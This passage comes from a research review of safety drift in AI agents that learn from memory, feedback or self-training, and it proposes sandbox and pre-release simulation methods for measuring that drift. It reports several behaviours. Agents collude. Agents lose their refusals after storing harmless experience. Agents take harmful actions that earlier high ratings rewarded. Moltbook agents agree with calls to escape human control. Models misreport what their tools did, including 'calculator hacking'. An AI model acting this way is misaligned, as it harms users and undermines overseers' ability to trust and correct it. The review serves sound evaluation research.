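which means when p is above one half. After each round, every copy saw what the others had done and how it had turned out. When collusion needed only two or four participants, it became more common over three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged it. The same learning process therefore made behaviour better or worse depending on what the environment rewarded.

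### Drift through memory

Stored experience can weaken an agent's refusals even when it comes from harmless tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that records strategies from past tasks and uses them in later ones. They ran it on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, for three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

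Before collecting any strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the harmful code for 0.6%. Afterwards, with the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4% and produced the code for 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success.

Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful harm fell to 13.1%, so the instruction only partly reversed the decline in safety.

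This experiment compared prompts with and without strategies, which leaves open whether the strategies' content mattered or whether any extra text would have had the same effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful tasks. In all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks, the agent carried out more of the harmful tasks after collecting experience. The increases ranged from about 2 to 14 percentage points.

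Five of the models were also tested with the memories replaced by an equally long addition to the standing instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

| Model | No memories | With memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
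| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the memories must explain most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and found that the memories mostly described how to do a task. Instructions for lighting something, for example, are harmless in one household task but dangerous in another. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more memories at once, although each memory was harmless by itself.

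Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. Trying to correct this kind of drift may therefore make the product less useful.

Zhao and colleagues tested the household agents every 20 steps. The rate of harmful actions rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, but did not return to its original value in any model. In longer runs of over 800 steps, safety continued to decline, so the levelling off may have been temporary.

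This is the strongest evidence here for benign drift, because it covers several models, involves no attacker and controls for prompt length. But the agents collected their experience on benchmarks, and they could learn something different from a real user's mix of tasks.

### When good ratings teach a bad lesson

An agent that remembers which actions pleased people may repeat them where they do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained memories of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Seven leading models gave no unsafe answers when given the requests alone, but gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time on average when the memories were included. Telling the models not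 to treat memories as rules reduced this to 51.4%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 40 such cases. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe answers at most 10% of the time before they had any memories and at least 90% of the time afterwards. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. The sales results are harder to interpret because ten of the models already gave unsafe answers 40% to 80% of the time without memories. If the cases were split evenly, each area had only ten, so a single answer changed a rate by ten percentage points. The two studies share several researchers and a laboratory, so the second is not an independent replication.

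The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the tests show that a model will follow a bad lesson, but not that it would ever acquire one. A simulation by Shao and colleagues gives some evidence that it could. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed, and a test at round 50 would have given no hint of this. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

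Agents can store tools as well as notes. In another 25 cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless job that might lead it to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. They then gave it a similar job with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second jobs ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

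They also found that agents refused at most 7.28% of public code projects containing hidden malware. That is a serious weakness but not evidence of drift, because the test measured whether a model could spot malware without checking if experience had made it worse at doing so.

### Drift through weights and architecture

When a model trains itself, its safety can decline gradually. Shao and colleagues used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and measured their safety every ten steps. Safety showed a clear downward trend in both models, unlike the sudden collapse in the service simulation. The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before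 self-training.

Some of the models in this experiment were "base" versions, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, so their decline is weak evidence of how well an assistant's safety training would last. SEAgent, a finished agent that operates a computer, provides more relevant evidence. It initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself on tasks chosen from its own failures, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

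Unlike Cursor's models, none of these systems learned from real users. The results show that harmless training material can make a system less safe, but not how much a product would change when its developer tests every update and can correct the reward.

Changing how a system's components connect can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser revise the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B for 20 rounds, only to raise its scores on coding problems. The final workflow made three attempts at each problem and chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its rate of successful harm rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it would choose working malware over a harmless imitation.

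### Systems that did not get worse

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas Liu and colleagues tested, with or without memories. But it became less safe on all three of Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, so a model that passes one test for drift can evidently still drift in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also observed agents that could rewrite their own instructions, which were kept in a file describing each agent's core behaviour. The agents ran for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using an agent framework called OpenClaw. Agents built on the MiniMax-M2.1 model edited the file often, while agents built on weaker models rarely did. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left those instructions unchanged.

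The researchers then gave one of MiniMax's edited files to four models and tried 30 attacks that used instructions hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell for each model, from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10. The agents may have become more cautious from reading posts on the network, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety.

The result is limited evidence that experience can improve an agent's defences. Three of the four models used a file that another model had written, and two of the improvements were differences of a single attack. The test covered only this file, although the agents had also saved what they learned in logs and code. It also measured resistance to hidden instructions, so it does not show whether the agents would still refuse a harmful request from their own user.

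These studies cannot show how often benign drift occurs. Most of them used benchmarks, simulated users or handwritten memories. Ding and colleagues collected real sessions, but from 29 volunteers, and the sessions mainly revealed changes in manner. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes drift without an attacker as a possible result of keeping whatever updates worked locally. It does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. It also finds little research on what happens when a system resumes learning after a repair, and calls for studies that follow systems over time.

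### Changes in goals and values

These experiments measured behaviour, which can change without a change in the system's goals. The agent that handed out refunds may simply have learned a bad rule about ratings. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways deeper changes could happen.

The first is poor incentives. A system that learns on the job gets better at whatever the job rewards, and nobody has chosen those rewards with safety in mind. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. The refund simulation is a small example of the same effect of incentives.

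A system might also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose an agent notices that being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, decides that one matters more, and saves that conclusion, which can then influence every later session. The agent might even replace many specific values with one simple principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians. Such changes could turn out well or badly, and none of the experiments above tested them.

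Finally, values could spread between agents that share a memory, because one agent's conclusion in a shared file can become part of the others' instructions. Alex Mallen, cited in the essay, argues that values that make a system want long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give it a reason to shape later copies. The collusion game is the closest of these experiments, since each agent learned from a shared history, but a profitable strategy spread there rather than a value.

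All three would be harder to manage if a system could move arbitrarily far from the tested version and store its changes in a form people cannot read. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund habit to a particular incident because they had readable logs, but they had no such explanation for any particular drop in safety during the 200 steps of weight training.

### Whether drift is inevitable

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. The proof does not establish this as a law, so an evaluator of an isolated system still has to test whether it is getting worse, as well as how quickly.

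The argument represents human safety standards as a probability distribution over outputs, π\*, which gives high probability to safe outputs and low probability to unsafe ones. Let Θ(t) be the combined state of all the agents after round t. The system is isolated if, once we know its present state, the human standards tell us nothing more about its next state:

P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t), π\*) = P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t)).

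In such a system, the agents learn only from text that they generate themselves. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(π\*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π\*; Θ(t)),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The idea is that processing data cannot create new information about its source. Isolated agents therefore cannot recover information about human standards that they have lost.

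The inequality prevents information from increasing but does not require it to decrease, since its two sides can be equal in every round. For example, if an agent keeps its safety rules in one part of its state and new programming skills in another, and its updates alter only the skills, it can keep learning forever without losing any information about the rules.

Wang and colleagues also define π\* as one fixed distribution. A fixed quantity has zero mutual information with everything, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. We could repair this by treating the true human standards as uncertain and measuring how much the system's state reveals about which standards are correct, but this would measure knowledge rather than behaviour. Suppose the correct standard is either A or B, and a system always does the opposite of what the correct one requires. The system would get the highest possible score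 because its behaviour perfectly reveals the correct standard, even though it is never safe.

Wang and colleagues' second argument concerns systems that learn from a limited sample of their own outputs. If a group of safe outputs has probability p, a sample of N outputs will miss the whole group with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 1/10,000 and N = 10,000, the chance of missing it is about 37%. When this happens, the next round of training has no examples to maintain that behaviour.

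To get from there to a decline, they assume that a group of outputs loses probability whenever the sample contains nothing from the group or similar to it. They also assume that some of the system's important safe outputs are already this rare. Both assumptions may hold for some systems, but neither follows from isolation. Their corollary is that isolated learning "typically" leads to decline, which is weaker than their claim of impossibility.

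A system can also lose variety without becoming less safe. Suppose a system reproduces exactly the frequencies in each sample of its outputs. A rare output will disappear in some rounds and become too common in others, and over time the system will settle on a few outputs. But the total probability of safe outputs will stay the same on average, because random sampling does not favour unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues measure safety by how far the system's outputs diverge from π\*, so they would count this narrowing as a decline. By that measure, a system that answered every dangerous request with the same refusal could look less safe than one that varied its wording.

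The sampling argument offers a plausible cause of drift. A system that practises only harmless tasks gets no examples of refusing, and may get worse at it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that memories of harmless tasks increased harmful behaviour and memories of refusals reduced it. The argument is a good reason to look for drift in systems that rarely encounter dangerous requests, but it doesn't prove that they must drift.

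Wang and colleagues also ran two isolated systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. The system that updated its weights became less truthful, and the average harmfulness of its answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The system that used memory became vulnerable to attack more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. These results are evidence that the two small systems tend to decline, but 20 rounds cannot show that every such system would.

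Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, which they treat as a closed society. They describe agents building up a fictional lobster religion, agreeing with calls to escape human control and repeating the same empty reply. They do not report how common such exchanges were or whether the agents had behaved better earlier. Liu and colleagues also concluded that people had strongly influenced Moltbook's content, so it was not closed.

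Commercial products are usually even less isolated. Cursor's models, for example, learn from programmers' reactions, which provide outside information about what people want, so the proof does not apply to them. They can still become unsafe, because human feedback can also teach a system the wrong behaviour, as the high rating did for the agent that learned to hand out refunds.

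## Sandboxes that let a system develop before release

The drift experiments showed that experience can make a system less safe, but not how often a product's users would encounter this. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose estimating that frequency before release in a trajectory sandbox, a controlled environment where many instances of a system go through long interactions while evaluators test them at intervals. The aim, which they call landscape characterisation, is to map which behavioural profiles a system can reach and how probable each is under given conditions.

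Evaluators would want to know what share of CodeBot instances would write malware after six months of ordinary programming. They would also want to know how easily an attacker could get a well-behaved instance to write malware, and whether CodeBot's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities would keep growing or reach a limit. Simulating ordinary use addresses only the first question. To answer the other two, evaluators need to choose inputs that test them directly.

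*AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox more generally as a controlled environment for testing AI systems at limited risk, with ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and record evidence. A trajectory sandbox needs all of this and must also let the system change during testing.

### How a sandbox would work

No full version seems to exist yet, but one could run as follows:

1. Start many instances from the release snapshot, each with an empty memory.
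2. Give each instance a long series of inputs, spread over many sessions.
3. Return feedback on its outputs.
4. Let it adapt in every way that the product will, including through memory and weight updates together if the product uses both.
5. At regular intervals, copy the instance, switch off the copy's learning and test the copy.
6. Record the scores, delete the copy and let the original continue.

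Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which lets them repeat a sequence exactly or change one thing at a time. But a scripted user sends the same next message whatever CodeBot has just said. A simulated user, played by another AI model, can accept a suggestion, complain about a refusal or change the subject, so CodeBot's behaviour affects the inputs it receives next.

The system can also choose its own inputs, as an agent does when it decides which file to open. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent works through a series of machine-learning research tasks. The agent forms hypotheses, edits code and runs it, so its choices determine which results it sees. The benchmark measures how the agent's experience of earlier tasks changes its starting point, exploration and final result.

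Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections, and a system may learn different things from each. The customer-service agent that began handing out refunds had learned from a high rating, and a rule that checked whether each refund was justified would have taught it something else. A sandbox should therefore use the kind of feedback that the product will receive. If CodeBot will learn from users' approval, a sandbox that rewards it only for code that passes tests could fail to reproduce the pressure that weakens its refusals.

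Evaluators also need a record of what happened between tests. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends logging the elapsed time, additions to memory, conflicts between memories, feedback and changes to tools. The test scores can go in a table whose entry R(t, i) is the score on test i after update t. Each column then shows how a single capability or propensity changed, and the log may show why.

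The log should include the rule the system uses to decide what to keep. Chen and colleagues warn that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift, because the rule for selecting updates may have changed too. For example, an agent might save only the lessons it rates as helpful. If its standard for "helpful" shifts, each new lesson could meet the current standard even though the agent would have rejected it at release.

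### Why the tests use a copy

Pacchiardi and colleagues say the sandbox should suspend a system's learning during tests. If CodeBot learned from its tests and its refusal rate rose, evaluators could not tell whether it had become safer or only better at passing the tests.

The tests would also distort the experience the sandbox is supposed to simulate. Suppose each instance of CodeBot goes through 200 sessions of 20 requests, and evaluators test it ten times with 1,000 items each time. It would receive 4,000 ordinary requests and 10,000 test items, so most of its experience would be tests. Testing a copy and then deleting it keeps those items out of the original's history.

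How evaluators switch off learning depends on the kind of adaptation. For parameter-based adaptation, they stop the updates. For storage-based adaptation, they let the copy read its store but not write to it. In-context adaptation can't be switched off, because each question enters the context and can influence the next answer. Evaluators must instead restore the saved context before asking another question, much as Ding and colleagues did when they asked coding agents unrelated questions in the middle of real sessions. A multi-turn test has to allow in-context adaptation until the conversation ends.

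The interval between tests also matters. If a system is tested ten times over 200 sessions, or once every 20 sessions, a lapse that starts and ends between tests would go unnoticed. De Lange and colleagues found such lapses in image-recognition networks. Evaluators could run a short test after every session and the full set only when the short test shows a change, although the short test would miss any problem it did not cover.

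### What a sandbox costs and what it can show

Suppose evaluators follow 300 instances for 200 sessions each, and test each instance ten times with 1,000 items. The tests require

300 × 10 × 1,000 = 3 million test runs,

on top of 60,000 simulated sessions. This is a lot, but far less than the billion runs a day needed to re-test a million private assistants, because the sandbox tests a sample once, before release.

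Now suppose none of the 300 instances ends with a harmful profile. If each had an independent probability p of ending badly, the chance of seeing no bad endings would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1%. In a population of a million instances, that limit still allows for up to about 10,000 bad ones, though the true number might be zero.

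Reducing the upper bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trajectories:

| Trajectories with no bad ending | Test runs | 95% upper bound | Bad instances still possible in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 30 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 300 million | 0.01% | 100 |

A developer could use the smallest of these to check whether an assistant commonly becomes rude or careless. The same test would be poor evidence about a rare but catastrophic harm, because even 100 instances willing to help with a weapon could be too many.

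The bound also depends on how well the tests detect a harmful profile. If they detect only half of the harmful instances, 300 clean results are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are requests for malware, and the evaluators flag any instance that refuses fewer than 90% of them. An instance with a true refusal rate of 95% would score below 90% about once in 850 tests. Over 3,000 tests, chance alone would produce three or four false alarms. The evaluators should retest a flagged instance with new items before they conclude that it has drifted.

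### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats the 300 trajectories as independent, but not the 3,000 tests, because the ten tests of each instance share the same history. Counting every test separately would wrongly give a bound of 0.1%. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay fixed, draws this distinction for repeated trials. Trials are independent if the agent has no memory or its memory never changes, but not if it learns between them.

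Separate instances can also fail to be independent. Suppose evaluators write ten scripts and run 30 instances on each. If the script determines how an instance turns out, they have observed only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Using one AI model to play every user may cause a milder form of this problem, because the simulated users could share habits that real users don't.

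Shared learning is harder to sample. In a product like Composer, where all users train the same model, 300 simulated users would produce only one trajectory, so evaluators would have to simulate the whole population 300 times to get the same bound. But a developer can test each update to a shared model before releasing it, so the sandbox is most useful for private adaptation.

The simulated inputs must also resemble real use. Suppose 5% of CodeBot's users are security testers, and one in five of their instances develops a harmful profile, while nobody else's does. Out of a million instances, 10,000 would then become harmful. If security testers make up only 0.5% of the users in the sandbox, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 trajectories produces a harmful profile. In that case, the evaluators would correctly report an upper bound of 1% for the simulated population, but the 95% confidence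 would not apply to real users.

If evaluators know that security testers are a small but important group, they can assign 100 of the 300 trajectories to that group and weight the results by its real share of users. They would then almost certainly find the problem. But this cannot help with a kind of use that nobody thought to include. *AI Sandboxes* argues more generally that evidence from a sandbox does not support claims about deployment outside the conditions the evaluators modelled and measured. Here those conditions include the number of sessions, so 200 good sessions are not evidence about the 400th. A system might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

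### Searching for harmful trajectories

To learn what an attacker could do, evaluators have to search for harmful trajectories. A search can try many inputs, keep those that weaken CodeBot's refusals and build on them. One success proves that a harmful trajectory exists, but the success rate measures the attacker's skill against CodeBot rather than how often such trajectories occur with ordinary users. If an automated attacker succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, evaluators can't conclude that 40% of instances will go wrong.

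Evaluators also learn little about attackers from simulating ordinary use. Suppose a harmful trajectory requires 12 particular messages in a row, and an ordinary user has a one in ten chance of sending each at the right time. The full sequence has a probability of one in a trillion, so evaluators would almost certainly not see it in a sample of typical use, but an attacker who knows the sequence can send it every time. Evaluators should therefore report results for ordinary use and for attacks separately. Adding 100 failed attacks to 300 typical trajectories does not lower the upper bound on the probability of harm in ordinary use.

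The two methods can still complement each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to know how close dangerous states are to the states a system normally reaches, because that distance shows how much effort an attack would take. Evaluators could save instances after 0, 50, 100 and 200 sessions of ordinary use and attack copies of each. If an attack takes 40 messages at release but only six after 100 sessions, ordinary use has made CodeBot easier to steer, even if its refusal rate on the standard tests has not changed.

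A failed search proves less than a successful one because the attacker may have been too weak or started from the wrong states. A system may settle into several different patterns of behaviour, including some that sampling and search have both missed.

Evaluators could similarly misjudge a system's limits. They can feed CodeBot months of material chosen to improve its hacking skills and see where its scores stop rising, but the plateau may be temporary. Zhao and colleagues saw a temporary plateau in safety, which declined further in longer runs.

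### Separating learning from prior ability

A sandbox has to distinguish the effects of experience from the ability a system already had. In *Learning on the Job*, one agent with no memory passed only 6.4% of its trials, but when it passed a task once, it passed the same task on the next trial 61% of the time. It was mostly passing the same easy tasks again, which could be mistaken for remembering its solutions.

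Two tasks are enough to show the effect. If an agent passes one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, its average pass rate is 50%. But most of its passes come from the easy task, so the probability that a pass will be followed by another is

(0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 82%.

An agent that really remembers its solutions has to do better than this.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests each system with and without its accumulated experience. Its six tasks are exploring a database, fixing software bugs, monitoring radio signals, forecasting sales, estimating patients' survival and playing poker. Each task is a series of 12 to 120 problems that share a hidden structure. Two or three specialists in the field checked whether each task was realistic and offered something to learn.

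In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores the fraction of queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers which prices are in cents can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20, a price column is added and a table is renamed, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

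The benchmark's gain metric is the difference between two rewards on the same problem:

gain = reward with earlier experience − reward without it.

Suppose an agent with experience uses three queries and earns a reward of 0.8, while without experience it uses six and earns 0.6. The gain is 0.2. Asawa and colleagues then divide the average gain by the largest possible improvement. Here the reward could have risen by at most 0.4, so the normalised gain is 50%.

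Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest normalised gain, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, but on a scale with a common baseline it scored only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% for the full-history version. A system can evidently learn a good deal from experience and still perform poorly. Memory systems also often kept outdated beliefs or drew false generalisations.

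The same subtraction could measure changes in safety. In Zhao and colleagues' browser tests, the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose by 14 percentage points. A sandbox could report this change beside the gain in useful performance, to show developers how much safety the product loses as it improves.

On the benchmark's survival task, no system extracted the hidden structure, so there was almost no learning to measure. If evaluators filled a sandbox with tasks like this, or with unrelated tasks, a system might look stable because it had found nothing to learn. It could still change quickly when a real user gave it months of related work.

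As a sandbox, the benchmark lacks safety tests, simulated users and systems that update their weights. It measures an agent on the same problems the agent learns from, and doesn't test a copy separately. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times on each task. Even if all five runs of a system went well, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of bad runs would be 45%. Running many short trajectories seems affordable. A run cost between $7.60 and $62.80, so 300 would cost roughly $2,300 to $19,000 before any safety tests, although 200 full sessions would cost more.

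### Comparing updates with the released version

A sandbox also needs a fixed point of comparison. For self-driving cars, *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting version of each planner, the model that chooses a car's path. The researchers updated each planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one after another, and compared the results with its starting version. They tested two planners with four updating methods. They ran each combination three times, twice with the groups in one order but different random seeds and once in the reverse order, for a total of 24 runs.

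None of the 24 final versions drove measurably better than the version it started from. A common measure of forgetting, which compares a system's final score on each task with its score just after learning that task, would have missed much of the damage. For the planner PlanTF, this measure was only −0.007 on a driving score with a maximum of 1, but the score had fallen by 0.135 from the starting version. Most of the loss had occurred by the time PlanTF finished learning each group, so the usual comparison began too late. Similarly, if CodeBot's refusals weakened in its first week and then stayed weak, a comparison with week one would show no problem.

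The results also depended on the kind of test. Six of PlanTF's 12 final versions looked better than the original when the researchers compared the planner's intended path with a recorded one. All 12 scored worse than the original when the planner drove a simulated car, where each decision affected the situation it faced next. Driving is very different from conversation, but this is a good reason to test CodeBot with both recorded prompts and users who react to its replies.

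Li and colleagues could also separate the effect of order from random variation in training. They ranked the four updating methods by final performance and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Agreement was 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for a second planner, Diffusion Planner, when only the random seed changed, but fell to 0.41 and −0.03 when they reversed the order.

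One group of scenes, labelled "stationary", explains much of this for Diffusion Planner. Under one updating method, training on that group badly damaged the planner's driving. The planner started with a score of 0.823 and finished at 0.318 and 0.364 when the group came last. When the group came first, later updates repaired most of the damage and the final score was 0.776. A sandbox that varied the random seed but always used the same order of experiences would therefore miss an important source of variation. Sandboxes should also report the worst score along each trajectory, since users would encounter a damaged version before later updates repaired it.

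Average scores can hide changes in individual cases. In 576 comparisons of PlanTF's results just after it learned a group with its results at the end, it failed 116 scenarios it had previously passed and passed 117 it had previously failed. The overall pass rate barely changed, but a passenger would care which scenarios the system failed. CodeBot could keep the same refusal rate while starting to comply with requests that are more dangerous. Evaluators should compare results item by item and allow for chance, since runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

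The researchers divided existing driving records into groups and used them to update the planners offline, so these experiments did not involve learning during use. The planners also performed one narrow task, so the benchmark has no equivalent of a broad behavioural profile.

### What the drift experiments can contribute

Experiments on drift are closer to a sandbox in what they measure. Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps, which is close to regular probing, but the agents' experience came from benchmarks rather than a realistic mix of users.

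Han and colleagues also built an environment that reacts to what a system does. Besides their maths and collusion experiments, they had eight agents negotiate over a number for six rounds, with some instructed to push it up and the others to push it down. After each round, the agents scored and commented on one another's proposals, so each agent's behaviour affected what the others saw next. The researchers counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its assigned direction.

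Over six rounds of negotiation, agents built on GPT models kept to their roles fairly well at first, but violations often began to rise faster around the third round. A smaller model with extra training for its role had few violations throughout. A two-round test could have missed this difference. However, abandoning a negotiating role isn't necessarily harmful, and six rounds within one context don't show how months of accumulated memory would affect an agent.

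The table compares these experiments with the sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

| Work | What adapts | What the researchers measured | What a sandbox would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Context and stored notes | Task performance with and without experience | Safety tests on copies, simulated users and weight updates |
| Li and colleagues | Weights, updated offline | Driving compared with the starting version | Learning from use and a broader profile |
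| Zhao and colleagues | Stored experience | Harmful tasks carried out, at regular intervals | A realistic mix of users and weight updates |
| Han and colleagues | Context | Tool use, collusion and role violations | Lasting memory and much longer trajectories |

None of them estimates how likely a product is to develop a harmful profile in ordinary use. But evaluators could build a small first sandbox from these parts. They could have a coding agent with memory work for several simulated programmers, vary the order of the jobs, and periodically test copies of the agent on Zhao and colleagues' harmful tasks. A second set of agents would do the same jobs with their memories cleared after each job. Even 50 such trajectories could reveal a common problem, although finding no problem in 50 trajectories would still leave an upper bound of about 6% on its rate.

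## How well a simulation before release predicts behaviour after it

The bound from a sandbox holds only if the simulated inputs resemble real use, and evaluators can't confirm that until after release. OpenAI has made this check for a simpler kind of simulation, Deployment Simulation, which replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how often that model will misbehave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports that the forecasts were usually close. However, each simulation covers a single reply, which is much easier to predict than what a learning system will do after months of use.

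### Replaying real conversations

When model X is about to replace model Y, the method works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to that message. This is the prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply in place of Y's.
3. Search X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
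5. After release, run the same graders on X's real replies and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their data. They left out enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as extremist material, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's result.

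The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then revised them afterwards using a more realistic simulation. They did this before looking at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts were blind to the results but not strictly made before release. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour in the old and new models to predict whether each kind would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. The exception was a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

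OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted seven of the 13 changes. Three of the six failures were on extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and so showed no difference between them. The simulation still did better on the other ten changes, predicting nine correctly, while the challenging prompts predicted seven.

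Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
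|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This overstates how well the simulation predicts behaviour, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

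A preregistered test compared these two forecasts directly. If a forecast gives probability p to a kind of misbehaviour, and K of N replies turn out to contain it, its score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Common misbehaviour affects this score most. The large success on lying about tools and the large failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

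Developers want a forecast to warn them of changes, which reusing the old rates can never do. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But before release, a developer can't know which categories those will be, only which forecasts differ a lot from the current rates. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts implied a change from GPT-5.2's rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight had the right direction. That is a reason to investigate a predicted change before acting on it.

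In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. This is a single success, because calculator hacking was the only new misalignment known from the period. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

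The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also regenerated GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from its own deployment. If A is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on old GPT-5.2 conversations, B is its simulated rate on GPT-5.4 conversations, and R is its real rate, then

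A / R = (A / B) × (B / R).

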